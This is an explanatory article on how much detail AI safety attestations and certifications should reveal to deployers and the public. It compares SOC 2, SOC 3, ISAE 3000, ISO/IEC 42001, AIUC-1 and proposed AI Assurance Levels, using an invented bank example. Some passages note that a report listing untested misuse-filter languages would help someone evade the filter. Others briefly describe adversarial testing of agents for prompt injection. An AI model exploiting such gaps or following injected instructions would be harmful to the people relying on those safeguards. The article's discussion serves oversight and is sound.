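# How much detail AI safety attestations should disclose to deployers and the public

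## What an AI safety attestation is and how much it can reveal

An AI safety attestation is an independent assessor's signed conclusion on whether an AI developer's safety claims or measures meet stated criteria. The model comes from older fields such as accounting, where auditors check company accounts for investors, and cloud computing, where firms commission outside examinations of their security to show to customers. AI developers have begun to follow this model. A safety framework is a company's own set of rules for keeping catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or large cyberattacks, to an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one as of May 2025. Two companies, Anthropic and G42, had by then committed to commission outside reviews of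 whether they follow theirs.

The assessor in such a review always learns more than readers of the attestation do. A developer can publish one sentence stating that it met the criteria, or a list of every safety measure the assessor tested and every failure the assessor found. People disagree about how much should reach the businesses that build on a model, and how much the public, because findings that help a customer judge a product can also help someone attack it.

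### The parties and the parts

Most of the vocabulary comes from accounting. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers engagements other than audits and reviews of past financial accounts. Every engagement has at least three parties: the practitioner who does the work and signs, the responsible party who answers for the thing under examination, and the intended users. In AI, the practitioner is the assessor and the responsible party is the developer, the company that builds the model. The intended users include the developer's board, regulators, the public, and deployers, meaning organisations that use the developer's model in their products or operations. The developer may hire the assessor and may be one of the users, but under the standard it cannot be the only user.

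An attestation covers a subject matter, which may be a single model, a product or a company's whole approach to managing risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a favourable finding about a company's best-run product can be true and still mislead, since the same company may run riskier models internally or for particular customers. The assessor judges the subject matter against criteria, which may be a law, an industry standard or the developer's own framework. The choice of criteria matters because a company can pass a review by following a weak framework of its own. Homewood and colleagues separate compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough.

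Criteria tend to be too general to test directly, so the developer or a contractor translates them into controls, which are specific measures meant to reduce a risk. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release) accurate after release. The controls include two named staff members who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats and a check-in meeting after each release. The assessor tests each control it selects, perhaps by inspecting records, watching the procedure, questioning staff or repeating the procedure independently. It records an exception for any control that did not work as described, then weighs the exceptions together and signs a conclusion.

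An assessor can reach a favourable conclusion despite finding several exceptions. Under the IAASB rules, the assessor must modify the conclusion when problems are material, which roughly means serious enough to affect users' decisions, or when a limit on the assessor's access may have had a material effect. The report can include smaller findings, but the assessor keeps them separate from the conclusion and words them to make clear that they do not weaken it.

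### Depth of work and detail of reporting

The amount of work an assessor did is separate from how much of it the report discloses, but readers can easily mistake a long report for a thorough assessment. Professional standards use the labels "reasonable" and "limited" assurance to indicate the depth of the work. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lowest, a small team spends a few weeks testing one system through the customer interface and takes much of what the company says on trust, at an estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months, adds internal documents and staff interviews, and might cost $1 million or more. The top two levels, which are meant to catch deliberate deception, involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues did not think either was feasible yet.

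The paper gives a one-sentence sample conclusion for each level. At the lowest level, the assessor reports finding no evidence, within a three-week evaluation, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the third level, the assessor reports continuous sight of all major training runs and no undisclosed runs above an agreed size. If the first conclusion omitted "three-week", readers could not tell how little work it was based on.

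Software security already has reports that involve equal work but disclose different amounts of detail. American accountants issue System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports on companies that provide services to other businesses. The fullest common version for security is the SOC 2 type 2 report, which covers how controls operated over a period. According to *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), it contains a description of the system, a written assertion by management, the assessor's opinion, and the tests of controls with their results. A SOC 3 report addresses the same kinds of control in less detail, and companies can distribute it freely for that reason, according to *SOC 2® Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2023) from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The audit firm Schellman explains that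 a SOC 3 report keeps the opinion and the assertion, shortens the system description, and omits the tests and results. The accounting firm PBMares also says in *SOC 3 Reports* that the two reports use the same criteria and differ in presentation.

The reverse, a long report based on shallow work, is just as easy to produce. An assessor could fill fifty pages from organisation charts, board minutes and published policies. Homewood and colleagues note that a review confined to such sources gives limited assurance of actual compliance, because the assessor never sees the logs and internal messages that would show a control failing. Length is a choice about how to communicate the work. The IAASB framework lets the assessor pick a "short-form" or "long-form" report according to what users need. Either way, the assessor must keep a file, which almost no readers see, detailed enough for an experienced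 outsider to follow the procedures, results and main judgments.

### Five degrees of disclosure

Homewood and colleagues list four levels of disclosure a company can choose after a review: no information, a statement that the review occurred, a summary report, or a detailed report with planned follow-up actions. The statement may or may not include the overall result. It makes sense to count these two versions separately, giving five levels, because knowing that a review occurred is very different from knowing what it concluded.

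With no disclosure, outsiders do not learn that an assessment happened. A bare statement that one took place is normal in nuclear power, where the industry's peer reviews are confidential but a plant may say that it had one. A summary certificate adds that the developer met the criteria, but does not describe the tests or results. Technology companies do this when they advertise a security certification and keep the underlying report under a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report discloses slightly more. A summary report describes the scope of the work, the main findings and the limits. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the assessor write it, so that the company is less tempted to select only the favorable parts. A control-by-control report, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report, lists each control, the test and the result.

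Actual documents will sometimes fall between these degrees, and a developer can give one version to its customers and another to the public.

### An invented example: a bank buys a model

Suppose that a bank wants a language model to answer customer-support questions. The bank, the developer and every quotation in the table below are invented. The developer has hired an assessor, who tested 40 controls and found three exceptions:

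- The developer's periodic reviews of which employees can reach sensitive systems ran late.
- The developer is supposed to test its misuse filter, the software that blocks harmful requests, in all eight languages the model supports. It had tested six, leaving out Polish and Vietnamese.
- The developer promises customers advance notice of changes to the model, and it sent two notices late.

The assessor judged that none of this was material, alone or together, and signed a favourable conclusion. The table is based on the assumption that the developer publishes each version, so the bank and the public can read the same text.

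| Degree | What both would read | What the bank gets from it | What a member of the public gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No document | Only the developer's sales material and the bank's own tests | No sign that anyone checked |
| Statement that an assessment took place | "An independent assessor has reviewed our safety controls." | A reason to ask for the result | Someone checked, with unknown outcome |
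| Summary certificate | "In our opinion, the developer's controls met the stated criteria in all material respects." | A favourable result and a name behind it, with no hint of exceptions | A pass, easily taken to mean that the assessor found no problems |
| Summary report | "We tested 40 controls and found exceptions in three: access reviews, language coverage of the misuse filter, and notices of model changes. We did not test how customers configure the model." | Three subjects to raise with the developer, and a warning about its own configuration | A pass with three weak spots, and little help in judging how bad they are |
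| Control-by-control report | "Control 23: test the misuse filter in all supported languages before release. Our test: inspected records for eight languages. Result: exception; no records for Polish or Vietnamese." | Enough to see whether the gap touches its own customers | The same facts among 39 other entries, many of them obscure to anyone who does not know the system |

The summary report is the first to include the exceptions, but only the control-by-control report has enough detail for the bank to decide what to do about the filter. If the bank has many Vietnamese-speaking customers, it can test the filter in Vietnamese itself, or wait for the developer to do so before offering the chat service in that language. If it serves customers only in English, the exception hardly matters. The assessor could not have decided this for the bank, because a single conclusion has to serve all the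 report's users as a group.

Brundage and colleagues observe that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. A bank that hears late about a change may be running a version that the assessor never examined, under an attestation that still appears to cover it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every certificate to name the conditions it rests on, including the model version and safety configuration, and a certificate can do that in one more line.

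The words "Polish or Vietnamese" are the most useful in the document both to the bank and to a person who wants to get a harmful request past the filter.

### What readers have to decide, and the arguments about detail

The bank has to decide whether to buy, for which uses and languages, on what contract terms, and with which safeguards of its own. It cannot hand that decision to the assessor. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency guidance on third party relationships* holds a bank as responsible for work it outsources as for work it does in-house. In a passage that the software vendor Prevalent reproduces, the guidance lets a bank review SOC reports and certifications, and suggests asking whether their scope and results fit the planned activity or call for more scrutiny. A bare certificate leaves that question mostly unanswered. The law firm Pinsent Masons similarly reads the European Banking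 Authority's outsourcing guidelines as forbidding financial institutions to rely solely on such documents over time. A member of the public faces a smaller and vaguer choice, such as whether to type account details into the bank's chat window or believe a developer that calls its products safe. The developer's board must decide what to repair and whether to hold back a release in the meantime, and a regulator must decide whether to step in.

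People who favour detail want deployers to be able to check an attestation. A control-by-control report lets a deployer see whether the assessor tested the thing it plans to use, and whether the exceptions are as minor as the conclusion implies. Detail also helps deployers compare developers, who can hold identical certificates even when one had no exceptions and the other had nine. But comparison requires a common format too, and AI does not have one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that without technical standards assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Even in the mature SOC 2 regime, companies may present the system description in a variety of formats, as AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) notes. Supporters of detail also want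 it to make developers accountable. Homewood and colleagues expect a published detailed report to give a company strong reasons to comply, whereas a company that announces only that a review took place may feel little pressure to fix what the assessor found.

The plainest argument against detailed disclosure is security. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people exploit them, and the example of the two untested languages shows how little detail they might need. Test records can also expose trade secrets about how a developer builds and runs its models. Redaction, the removal of sensitive passages, helps with both problems, but Homewood and colleagues expect some readers to suspect that the company has used it to hide bad results. Too much detail can also overwhelm readers. The *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*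 specifies that SOC 2 reports go only to readers who already understand the system and its risks, which suggests that the accountants fear misreading as well as leaks.

Where no law requires an assessment, a developer that fears a published list of exceptions can also agree to a narrower assessment or refuse one entirely. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers typically grant assessors inside access under individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Homewood and colleagues think that staff and managers may be more open with an assessor when the review stays confidential.

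## What professional standards require a report to say

A developer can negotiate the scope, timing and publication of an assessment. It has less room to negotiate the report's contents once the assessor claims to follow a professional standard, because the standard sets a minimum for what the assessor must write down. The obvious candidate for AI is ISAE 3000, the IAASB standard that accountants can use when a subject has no dedicated rules. Sustainability reporting was in that position for years, and FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* cites a finding that 99% of the world's largest audit firms used ISAE 3000 or a national equivalent in 2021, before the field had its own global standard.

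A competent AI assessor who is not an accountant may claim compliance with ISAE 3000 if the assessor and their firm follow rules on ethics, independence and quality control that are at least as demanding as those for accountants. The report has to name those rules. The IAASB warns against hedged claims of compliance, such as writing that the work was done "by reference to" the standard, because they can mislead readers.

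### Reasonable and limited assurance

Any assessor can reach a favourable conclusion about a control that is failing. ISAE 3000 calls the risk of this mistake "engagement risk" and uses it to define two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor does enough work to reduce the risk to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material problem. ISAE 3000 sets no numerical risk for either level. The IAASB thinks assurance does not ordinarily lend itself to measurement and leaves both levels to professional judgment.

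Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because assessors test samples, every control has inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance covers a wide range, from work that raises users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to work that stops just short of reasonable assurance. Two developers could therefore publish limited assurance reports with identical conclusions even though their assessors did very different amounts of checking.

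The difference shows in the grammar of the conclusion. Suppose that a developer has a control under which a safety officer must approve each model release in writing before customers get access. An assessor examines the first half of 2026. The two possible conclusions (both invented) would look like this:

- **Reasonable assurance:** "In our opinion, the developer obtained the safety officer's written approval before each model release between 1 January and 30 June 2026, in all material respects."
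- **Limited assurance:** "Based on the work described below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer failed, in any material respect, to obtain the safety officer's written approval before each model release between 1 January and 30 June 2026."

To sign the first conclusion, the assessor might take a full list of releases from the deployment logs, match each one to a signed approval and compare the times. To sign the second, the assessor might interview the safety officer, read the written procedure and look at two approvals. Roughly this difference is expected under ISAE 3000, which lets limited engagements rely more on questions to staff and broad comparisons of data, and less, if at all, on testing controls. If the developer had rushed out one release without approval, the log comparison would probably catch it. The interview might well miss it, and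 the second conclusion, that nothing had come to the assessor's attention, would still be accurate.

A negative conclusion is thus only as informative as the search behind it, so the summary of work performed matters more at the limited level. ISAE 3000 requires a summary in every report. In a limited assurance report, the assessor must add that the procedures were less extensive than for reasonable assurance and that the resulting assurance is substantially lower. The summary is ordinarily more detailed too, so assessors have to explain more when they have checked less, which runs against commercial instinct. The IAASB also suggests mentioning procedures that a reader might have expected but the assessor did not perform. In the example, the assessor could add one sentence: "We did not compare the approvals with the deployment logs." A deployer would learn more from that sentence than from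 the conclusion.

One factor in choosing between the levels of assurance is how serious the consequences for users would be if the assessor were wrong. The IAASB reasons that the worse those consequences are, the more assurance users need for it to be meaningful, and that in some cases only reasonable assurance is enough. Claims about catastrophic misuse of AI seem to be such a case. But the IAASB also lists users' expectations of speed and low cost as factors, and these favor less assurance.

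Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, the lower level, so vague criteria rule out both. If a developer's safety framework promises only to "maintain appropriate safeguards", the assessor has nothing to measure at either level.

### What a short report can leave out

ISAE 3000 requires every report to identify the subject, the criteria, the level of assurance and each party's responsibilities. The assessor must also summarise the work, state the conclusion, sign and date the report and, where appropriate, describe any significant inherent limitations. A short-form report ordinarily includes only these elements. A long-form report can add the terms of the engagement, findings on particular aspects, the assessor's qualifications, materiality thresholds and sometimes recommendations.

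By this measure, a one-line certificate is less than a short-form report. The IAASB does not allow an assessor to report with a symbol alone, because readers can misunderstand a symbol without the accompanying text. A written report must be readily available wherever the symbol appears, for instance through a link. This rule binds only the assessor, so a developer's marketing department can still quote the conclusion without the rest of the report unless the contract forbids it.

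A short-form report can omit a problem that the assessor judges immaterial, but even the shortest report must describe a material problem and reflect it in the conclusion. A *qualified* conclusion is favourable "except for" the problem. An *adverse* conclusion is unfavourable because the problem is both material and pervasive. In a *disclaimer*, the assessor declines to conclude because too much evidence was missing.

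Whether a short-form report discloses a gap can depend on that judgment. In the bank example, the assessor considered the untested languages immaterial, so readers of a short-form report would not learn of them. Had the assessor considered the gap material but confined to one area, the conclusion would have read, "In our opinion, except for the lack of misuse-filter tests in Polish and Vietnamese, the controls were effective in all material respects." A long-form report lets readers with unusual needs judge for themselves whether the gap is material.

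ISAE 3000 also lets an assessor give a separate conclusion on each part of a subject, at different levels of assurance. For example, an assessor might give reasonable assurance on a developer's release approvals, which leave signed records, but only limited assurance on its monitoring of misuse. This middle course would suit AI because readers would see which safety measures rest on firm evidence and which were examined less thoroughly, without attackers learning how any particular filter fails.

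An assessor's conclusion about a process also ordinarily covers only the period examined, and the assessor has no duty to do further work after the date of the report. The IAASB suggests reminding readers, where appropriate, that controls can become inadequate as conditions change. This reminder is boilerplate in a report on payroll controls, but it may describe the limitation that affects a deployer most when the report covers an AI model that the developer updates every few weeks.

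Few accounting firms can judge on their own whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, so many AI assessments will depend on outside specialists. Under ISAE 3000, the assessor who signs the report keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion, and any mention of a specialist must not imply that the responsibility is shared. Readers are more likely to misunderstand such a mention in a short-form report, which has little room for context. The IAASB (2026) has amended the standard to reflect new ethics rules on using external experts, for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

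### SOC 2 and SOC 3: one examination, two reports

ISAE 3000 lets the assessor choose the length of the report. The American SOC system offers a choice of two reports, the detailed SOC 2 and the SOC 3, which omits tests and results. According to the Journal of Accountancy, AICPA developed SOC reports as more businesses outsourced functions to other companies. A deployer that builds on someone else's model is outsourcing in the same sense.

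Firms typically prepare the detailed SOC 2 report and the public SOC 3 report together. According to PBMares, both rely on the same testing, and the public report spares a company with thousands of users from answering security questions one by one. A developer that has commissioned the detailed report has therefore already paid for most of the work behind the public one, so cost is a weak reason for publishing nothing.

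Sensiba's *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report* explains that every SOC 2 report includes a standard paragraph restricting its use because, according to accountants, readers need enough knowledge to interpret it. Schellman says this includes understanding the service and the limits of internal control. A reader without that knowledge might see three exceptions among 40 controls as a scandal, or a clean list as proof that nothing can go wrong. Schellman lists the typical readers as the company's own leadership, its customers, the customers' auditors and some prospective customers with a legitimate need.

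Sensiba, an audit firm, gives a second reason to restrict access, which is to keep the contents from competitors and people with bad intentions. The two reasons exclude different people, since a skilled attacker would have the knowledge to understand the report and an ordinary consumer who lacks it poses no threat. Neither reason excludes an academic who studies misuse filters, but such a person is not on Schellman's list because access in practice depends on a commercial relationship. If AI developers copied the SOC 2 model unchanged, they would shut out many of the outsiders best able to explain the findings to the public.

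Accountants consider some information about controls suitable for general readers. According to a comparison on the Department of Labor's website (2022), AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity report is meant to give general users useful information about a company's cybersecurity risk management and the effectiveness of its controls. It covers the company's whole programme, whereas a SOC 2 report describes the system behind a particular service.

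### What a deployer can do only with the detailed report

The detailed entry on the misuse filter let the bank check whether the gap affected its own customers, and the two other exceptions call for the same kind of judgment. Late reviews of employee access are serious if the bank sends account details through the model, since people who changed jobs at the developer may still have access to systems that hold those details. They are less serious if the bank removes personal data first. The test results would also show how late the reviews were. If the assessor inspected four quarterly reviews and found one nine days overdue, the bank might not be concerned. If the developer had skipped two quarters, the bank would want to know why the assessor called that immaterial. Late notices of model changes hurt a bank that retests its chat service before every change but hardly affect one whose contract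 fixes the model version.

A detailed report also lists the controls that customers must run for some of the developer's own controls to work. Accountants call these *complementary user entity controls*. The developer designs its system on the assumption that customers will run them, and they appear in the SOC 2 system description. For the bank, they might include limiting which employees hold the access keys to the model, keeping the misuse filter at the recommended setting and passing on reports of abuse within a day. The developer's assessor does not test whether any customer does these things. If the bank's engineers have loosened the filter to reduce false alarms, the assessor's favourable conclusion no longer applies to the service that the bank's customers use. A short public report may mention that customers have duties, but the bank needs the list to assign them.

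A report may also omit controls that belong to a supplier, which the bank may never have dealt with. Suppose the developer rents its computers from a cloud provider. Under the *inclusive method*, the system description covers the provider's relevant controls and the assessor tests them. Under the *carve-out method*, the description explains what the provider does and which controls the developer expects of it, but the assessor does not examine those controls. The bank then has to ask the provider for a separate report. Sensiba notes that cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure have a process for deciding who may see their reports.

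A carve-out can exclude something central from an AI assessment. If a cloud provider's guards and locks protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), a favourable opinion on the developer may rest on physical security that the assessor never examined. If an outside contractor watches for misuse at night, the opinion may also rest on unexamined monitoring. The detailed report lets the bank identify these gaps and decide which ones to address.

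Descriptions of the tests also help readers spot careless work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that accountants have warned that a push for high-volume, "fast and easy" SOC services may reduce quality and objectivity. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page points firms to ethics guidance on business arrangements with companies that sell SOC 2 tools. A bank that sees "inspected the policy document" beside every control can tell that the assessor never watched the controls operate, whereas a SOC 3 report from the same firm would show only a clean opinion.

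Most of these uses require a contract with the developer. A member of the public has no filter to configure or cloud provider to question, and apart from the exceptions, would find little to act on in a SOC 2 report.

### The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the roles, policies, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. The think tank CEPA lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders, and notes that some certificates cover only parts of a company's AI operations. ISO co-wrote the standard but does not certify organisations. Private certification bodies examine them, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers.

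A checklist from India's accreditation body, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), reproduces the rules for certificates. The certification body must put on the certificate the client's name and location, the dates certification takes effect and expires (or is due for renewal), an identification code, the standard and its edition, the scope, and its own name and address. Since 2025, it must also include on AI certificates the version of the statement of applicability on which it based the certificate, and a notice that the certificate does not authorise labelling products, processes or services.

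The statement of applicability lists the controls the developer has chosen and explains why it included or left out the controls in the standard's list. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, the statement defines the scope of the certification. The developer keeps the statement, and the certificate gives only its version. The certification body must keep what it learns confidential, except for information that it has told the developer it will publish or that the developer has made public. A deployer who reads "statement of applicability, version 3" on a certificate knows which document to request, but has to request it from the developer.

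Unlike SOC 2, certification gives outsiders the right to learn whether a given certificate is valid, who holds it and what it covers. The certification body must tell anyone who asks, except in rare cases, such as when security requires a limit on disclosure. A journalist can thus expose a false claim of certification but cannot find out what the examination found, because the certificate does not have to include tests, results or exceptions.

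Certificates also do not note what the client withheld. Before the examination, the certification body asks whether the client needs to withhold any confidential or sensitive records, including records about the design and effectiveness of controls. If the examiners decide that they cannot do an adequate job without the records, the certification cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. Otherwise, the examiners proceed without them, and readers of the certificate cannot tell that any records were withheld.

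The notice about labelling is needed because readers may take a certificate to mean that a company's models are safe. The certification body has examined how the company manages AI and has not certified any model. CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 AI's "first global trust mark" but points out that a certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT or prevent the misuse of Claude. The rules forbid clients to suggest in advertising that their models have been certified as safe. If they do, the certification body can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the violation or take legal action.

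Companies can disclose more than the rules require. Anthropic offers its certificate and an overview of the standard through its online Trust Center. Microsoft offers the certificate and the audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot through its Service Trust Portal. Confidentiality rules protect the client, so the client can choose to share the fuller report.

| | SOC 2 type 2 | SOC 3 | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
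|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a service, across a stated period | The same | The organisation's system for managing AI |
| Readers | Customers and other readers with enough knowledge | Anyone | Anyone to whom the company shows it |
| List of controls | In the report | Left out | In the statement of applicability, which the company keeps |
| Tests and results | Yes | No | No |
| Exceptions | Listed | Visible only if they change the opinion | Not listed |
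| Customers' own controls | Listed | At most a general mention | Not required |
| Renewal | A new examination for each period | The same | Three-year cycle with yearly checks |

The bank would probably want the first and third columns together. A SOC 2 report could show in detail that the developer's access controls worked without showing that anyone at the company is responsible for assessing AI risks. The certificate would support the claim that someone has that responsibility, but would give almost no information about whether the access controls worked.

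### AI-specific criteria in late 2026

Any gap in the criteria behind the two SOC reports is also a gap in the reports. Assessors use AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The current text dates from 2017, with guidance revised in 2022, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. KPMG divides the system under examination into infrastructure, software, procedures, people and data. A language model fits under software, but none of these five components directs an assessor to check whether the model will help a stranger write malware.

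AICPA is working on new attestation standards and, separately, a revision of its Trust Services Criteria. In February 2026, its Auditing Standards Board voted to consult on the new standards, partly to address sustainability and other emerging areas (AICPA, 2026). The consultation closed on 30 June, and Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* gives 15 June 2029 as the proposed starting date. The proposed standards cover how accountants examine and report, and would not change the criteria themselves. In *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG expects the revised criteria to include some designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, with new or enhanced material on AI.

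Meanwhile, firms are improvising ways to cover AI in SOC 2 reports. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* fits AI risks into the existing criteria using the general internal control framework behind them. The AICPA sees an opportunity for its members, and Carrie Kostelec of its staff argues in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that accountants' credibility and skills suit them to evaluating AI systems. For now, a deployer cannot assume that an AI company's SOC 2 report addresses AI safety at all, and has to check the list of controls. Readers of a SOC 3 report cannot do this because it omits the list.

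ISO's newest rules, ISO/IEC 42006, apply to the certifiers. Published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), they add AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including the two extra items on the certificate and a model certificate in an annex. ISO's reason for them is that people who examine AI management systems need specialised knowledge and clear rules. The British Standards Institution's (BSI) *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, describes certification of these systems as a new market that needs its own criteria for competence. The rules bar certifiers from selling AI consulting to their certification clients and from outsourcing the examination. In January 2026, Britain's accreditation service approved BSI as its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, according to CEPA. These developments should make certificates more dependable, but not more detailed.

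AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what an AI system does. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it for AI agents, which Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes as systems that plan, reason and act on their own, for instance by browsing the web or running code. According to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page, the scheme combines a structured audit with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. They check for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe tool use and prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a web page or email take over the agent. Sensiba explains that the assessor sends a final report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

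A company that passes AIUC-1 receives a certificate, a full report with the test results and a badge for its website footer or sales material, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC-1 produces a detailed document and a very coarse one from the same work, much as SOC 2 and SOC 3 do. For the bank, AIUC-1 would be relevant to the finished chat agent, with its instructions and access to accounts, while the developer's attestation covers the underlying model. The bank would still have to check which agent, tools and model version the assessor tested.

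The older forms of report suit some controls better than others. Release approvals and access reviews resemble the controls that accountants have always tested. Staff perform them on known dates and leave records, so an assessor can check a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. A misuse filter faces an unlimited variety of requests from people who adapt to it. Even if an assessor confirms that the developer ran its tests on schedule, the filter may still fail against a trick that nobody tried. To judge a claim that a filter works, readers need to know what the assessor attempted, how hard the assessor tried and with what access. The label "reasonable assurance" does not include this information.

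### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to convey that information. The table lists the time and access at each level and the kind of conclusion that level can support. The entries for AAL-1 and AAL-3 paraphrase sample conclusions from the paper.

| Level | Time and access | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, through the interface that customers use | A three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
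| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Findings on risks across the company, with less reliance on its own statements |
| AAL-3 | Continuous access | The assessor saw all major training runs, and there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access, with the fewest assumptions | The company has not deceived the assessor in any materially significant way |

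In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues regarded AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An assessor might need access to the model's internals, the training process, and records of governance and of how the company allocates computing power. To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggested that part of the assessment team could view the most sensitive items on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly.

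"Limited assurance" means different things on the AAL scale and in ISAE 3000. In ISAE 3000, it describes how much work the assessor did on a subject, which can be as broad as a whole company or as narrow as one approval step. On the AAL scale, it combines limits on confidence, scope and independence from the company's claims, so an assessor at the lower levels can report mainly on the properties of one system. Under ISAE 3000, an assessor who checked every log entry could give reasonable assurance that a safety officer signed every release. That work would fall far short of AAL-3 because the rest of the company would remain unexamined.

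The scales also differ in how they treat dishonesty. ISAE 3000 requires the assessor to exercise professional scepticism, but also to ask the company for a written statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of, and to weigh that statement against other evidence. Reasonable assurance makes a serious deception less likely to succeed but, unlike AAL-4, is not meant to rule one out. A deployer who takes "reasonable" to mean the top of the AAL scale would be trusting the developer far more than it realised.

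Brundage and colleagues also propose that a finding lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions stops being true, whereas a report under ISAE 3000 does not change after the assessor signs it. They call for periodic deep assessments, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring in between. A deployer can tell that a finding has lapsed only if the report names its key assumptions.

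The AAL scale is a proposal, while ISAE 3000 and the SOC reports rest on long professional practice. That practice is good evidence of what assessors can deliver and what business customers have learned to ask for, but much weaker evidence of what readers understand. The IAASB expects a summary of the work to help users understand a limited conclusion, and the AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports on the presumption that people without the right background would misread the test results. Both are reasonable guesses, but accountants can follow these standards for decades without learning whether readers, such as a purchasing manager at a bank, notice the word "limited".

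## Economic theory on detailed and coarse certification

Accountants restrict detailed reports because they expect some readers to misunderstand them. Most economic theory on certification assumes instead that buyers draw sound conclusions from what they see and what a seller leaves out. Even with such buyers, sellers may refuse to reveal much, and a certifier that wants to inform the public may do better by publishing less than it knows.

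### Why silence should look like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the basic argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, since buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". Likewise, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller foresees this and does best to state the true number.

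Economists call this process unravelling. An AI developer whose assessor found no exceptions would publish the full report, and deployers would then think less of every developer that had not. A developer with three exceptions would publish next, so that deployers would not mistake it for one with ten, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. If this argument held in practice, a law against false statements would make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

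*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect any withholding.

AI developers have not behaved this way, and by May 2025 few of those with safety frameworks had committed to an outside review. One likely reason is that deployers know less than Grossman's buyers, who know that the seller has counted the apples. A deployer often cannot tell whether a silent developer is hiding a poor report or never commissioned one. Partial withholding is also hard to detect, since an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not list any records that the client kept from the examiners.

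Disclosing results can also make a misuse filter easier to evade, so a developer with excellent results might keep them private. Deployers then can't assume that undisclosed results are poor, and a developer with poor results can give the same security reason for withholding them. This is probably the most serious problem for the unravelling argument in AI, because the security concern is real and outsiders have few ways to check when it applies.

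The buyers in Grossman's model are also identical, so they agree on which product is worst. A bank with many Vietnamese-speaking customers and a bank that works only in English would rank the same developers differently. Buyers can still be sceptical about one question at a time. The first bank can ask whether the developer tested its misuse filter in Vietnamese and assume the worst if it gets no answer. But the bank has to think of the question first, and a list of controls would help.

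Sellers sometimes have reason to withhold good news. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that when buyers have some information of their own, the sellers who barely meet a standard gain the most from announcing it, so announcing that one has met an easy standard can make a seller look weak. Sellers disclose fully when standards are hard enough or finely graded. A leading AI developer might therefore leave an easily earned certificate off its website, and the omission would not be a bad sign about its safety.

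The small number of leading AI developers favours unravelling. A deployer that has received detailed reports from three of them will notice that a fourth has not sent one. Such an omission would be much harder to notice in a market with thousands of sellers.

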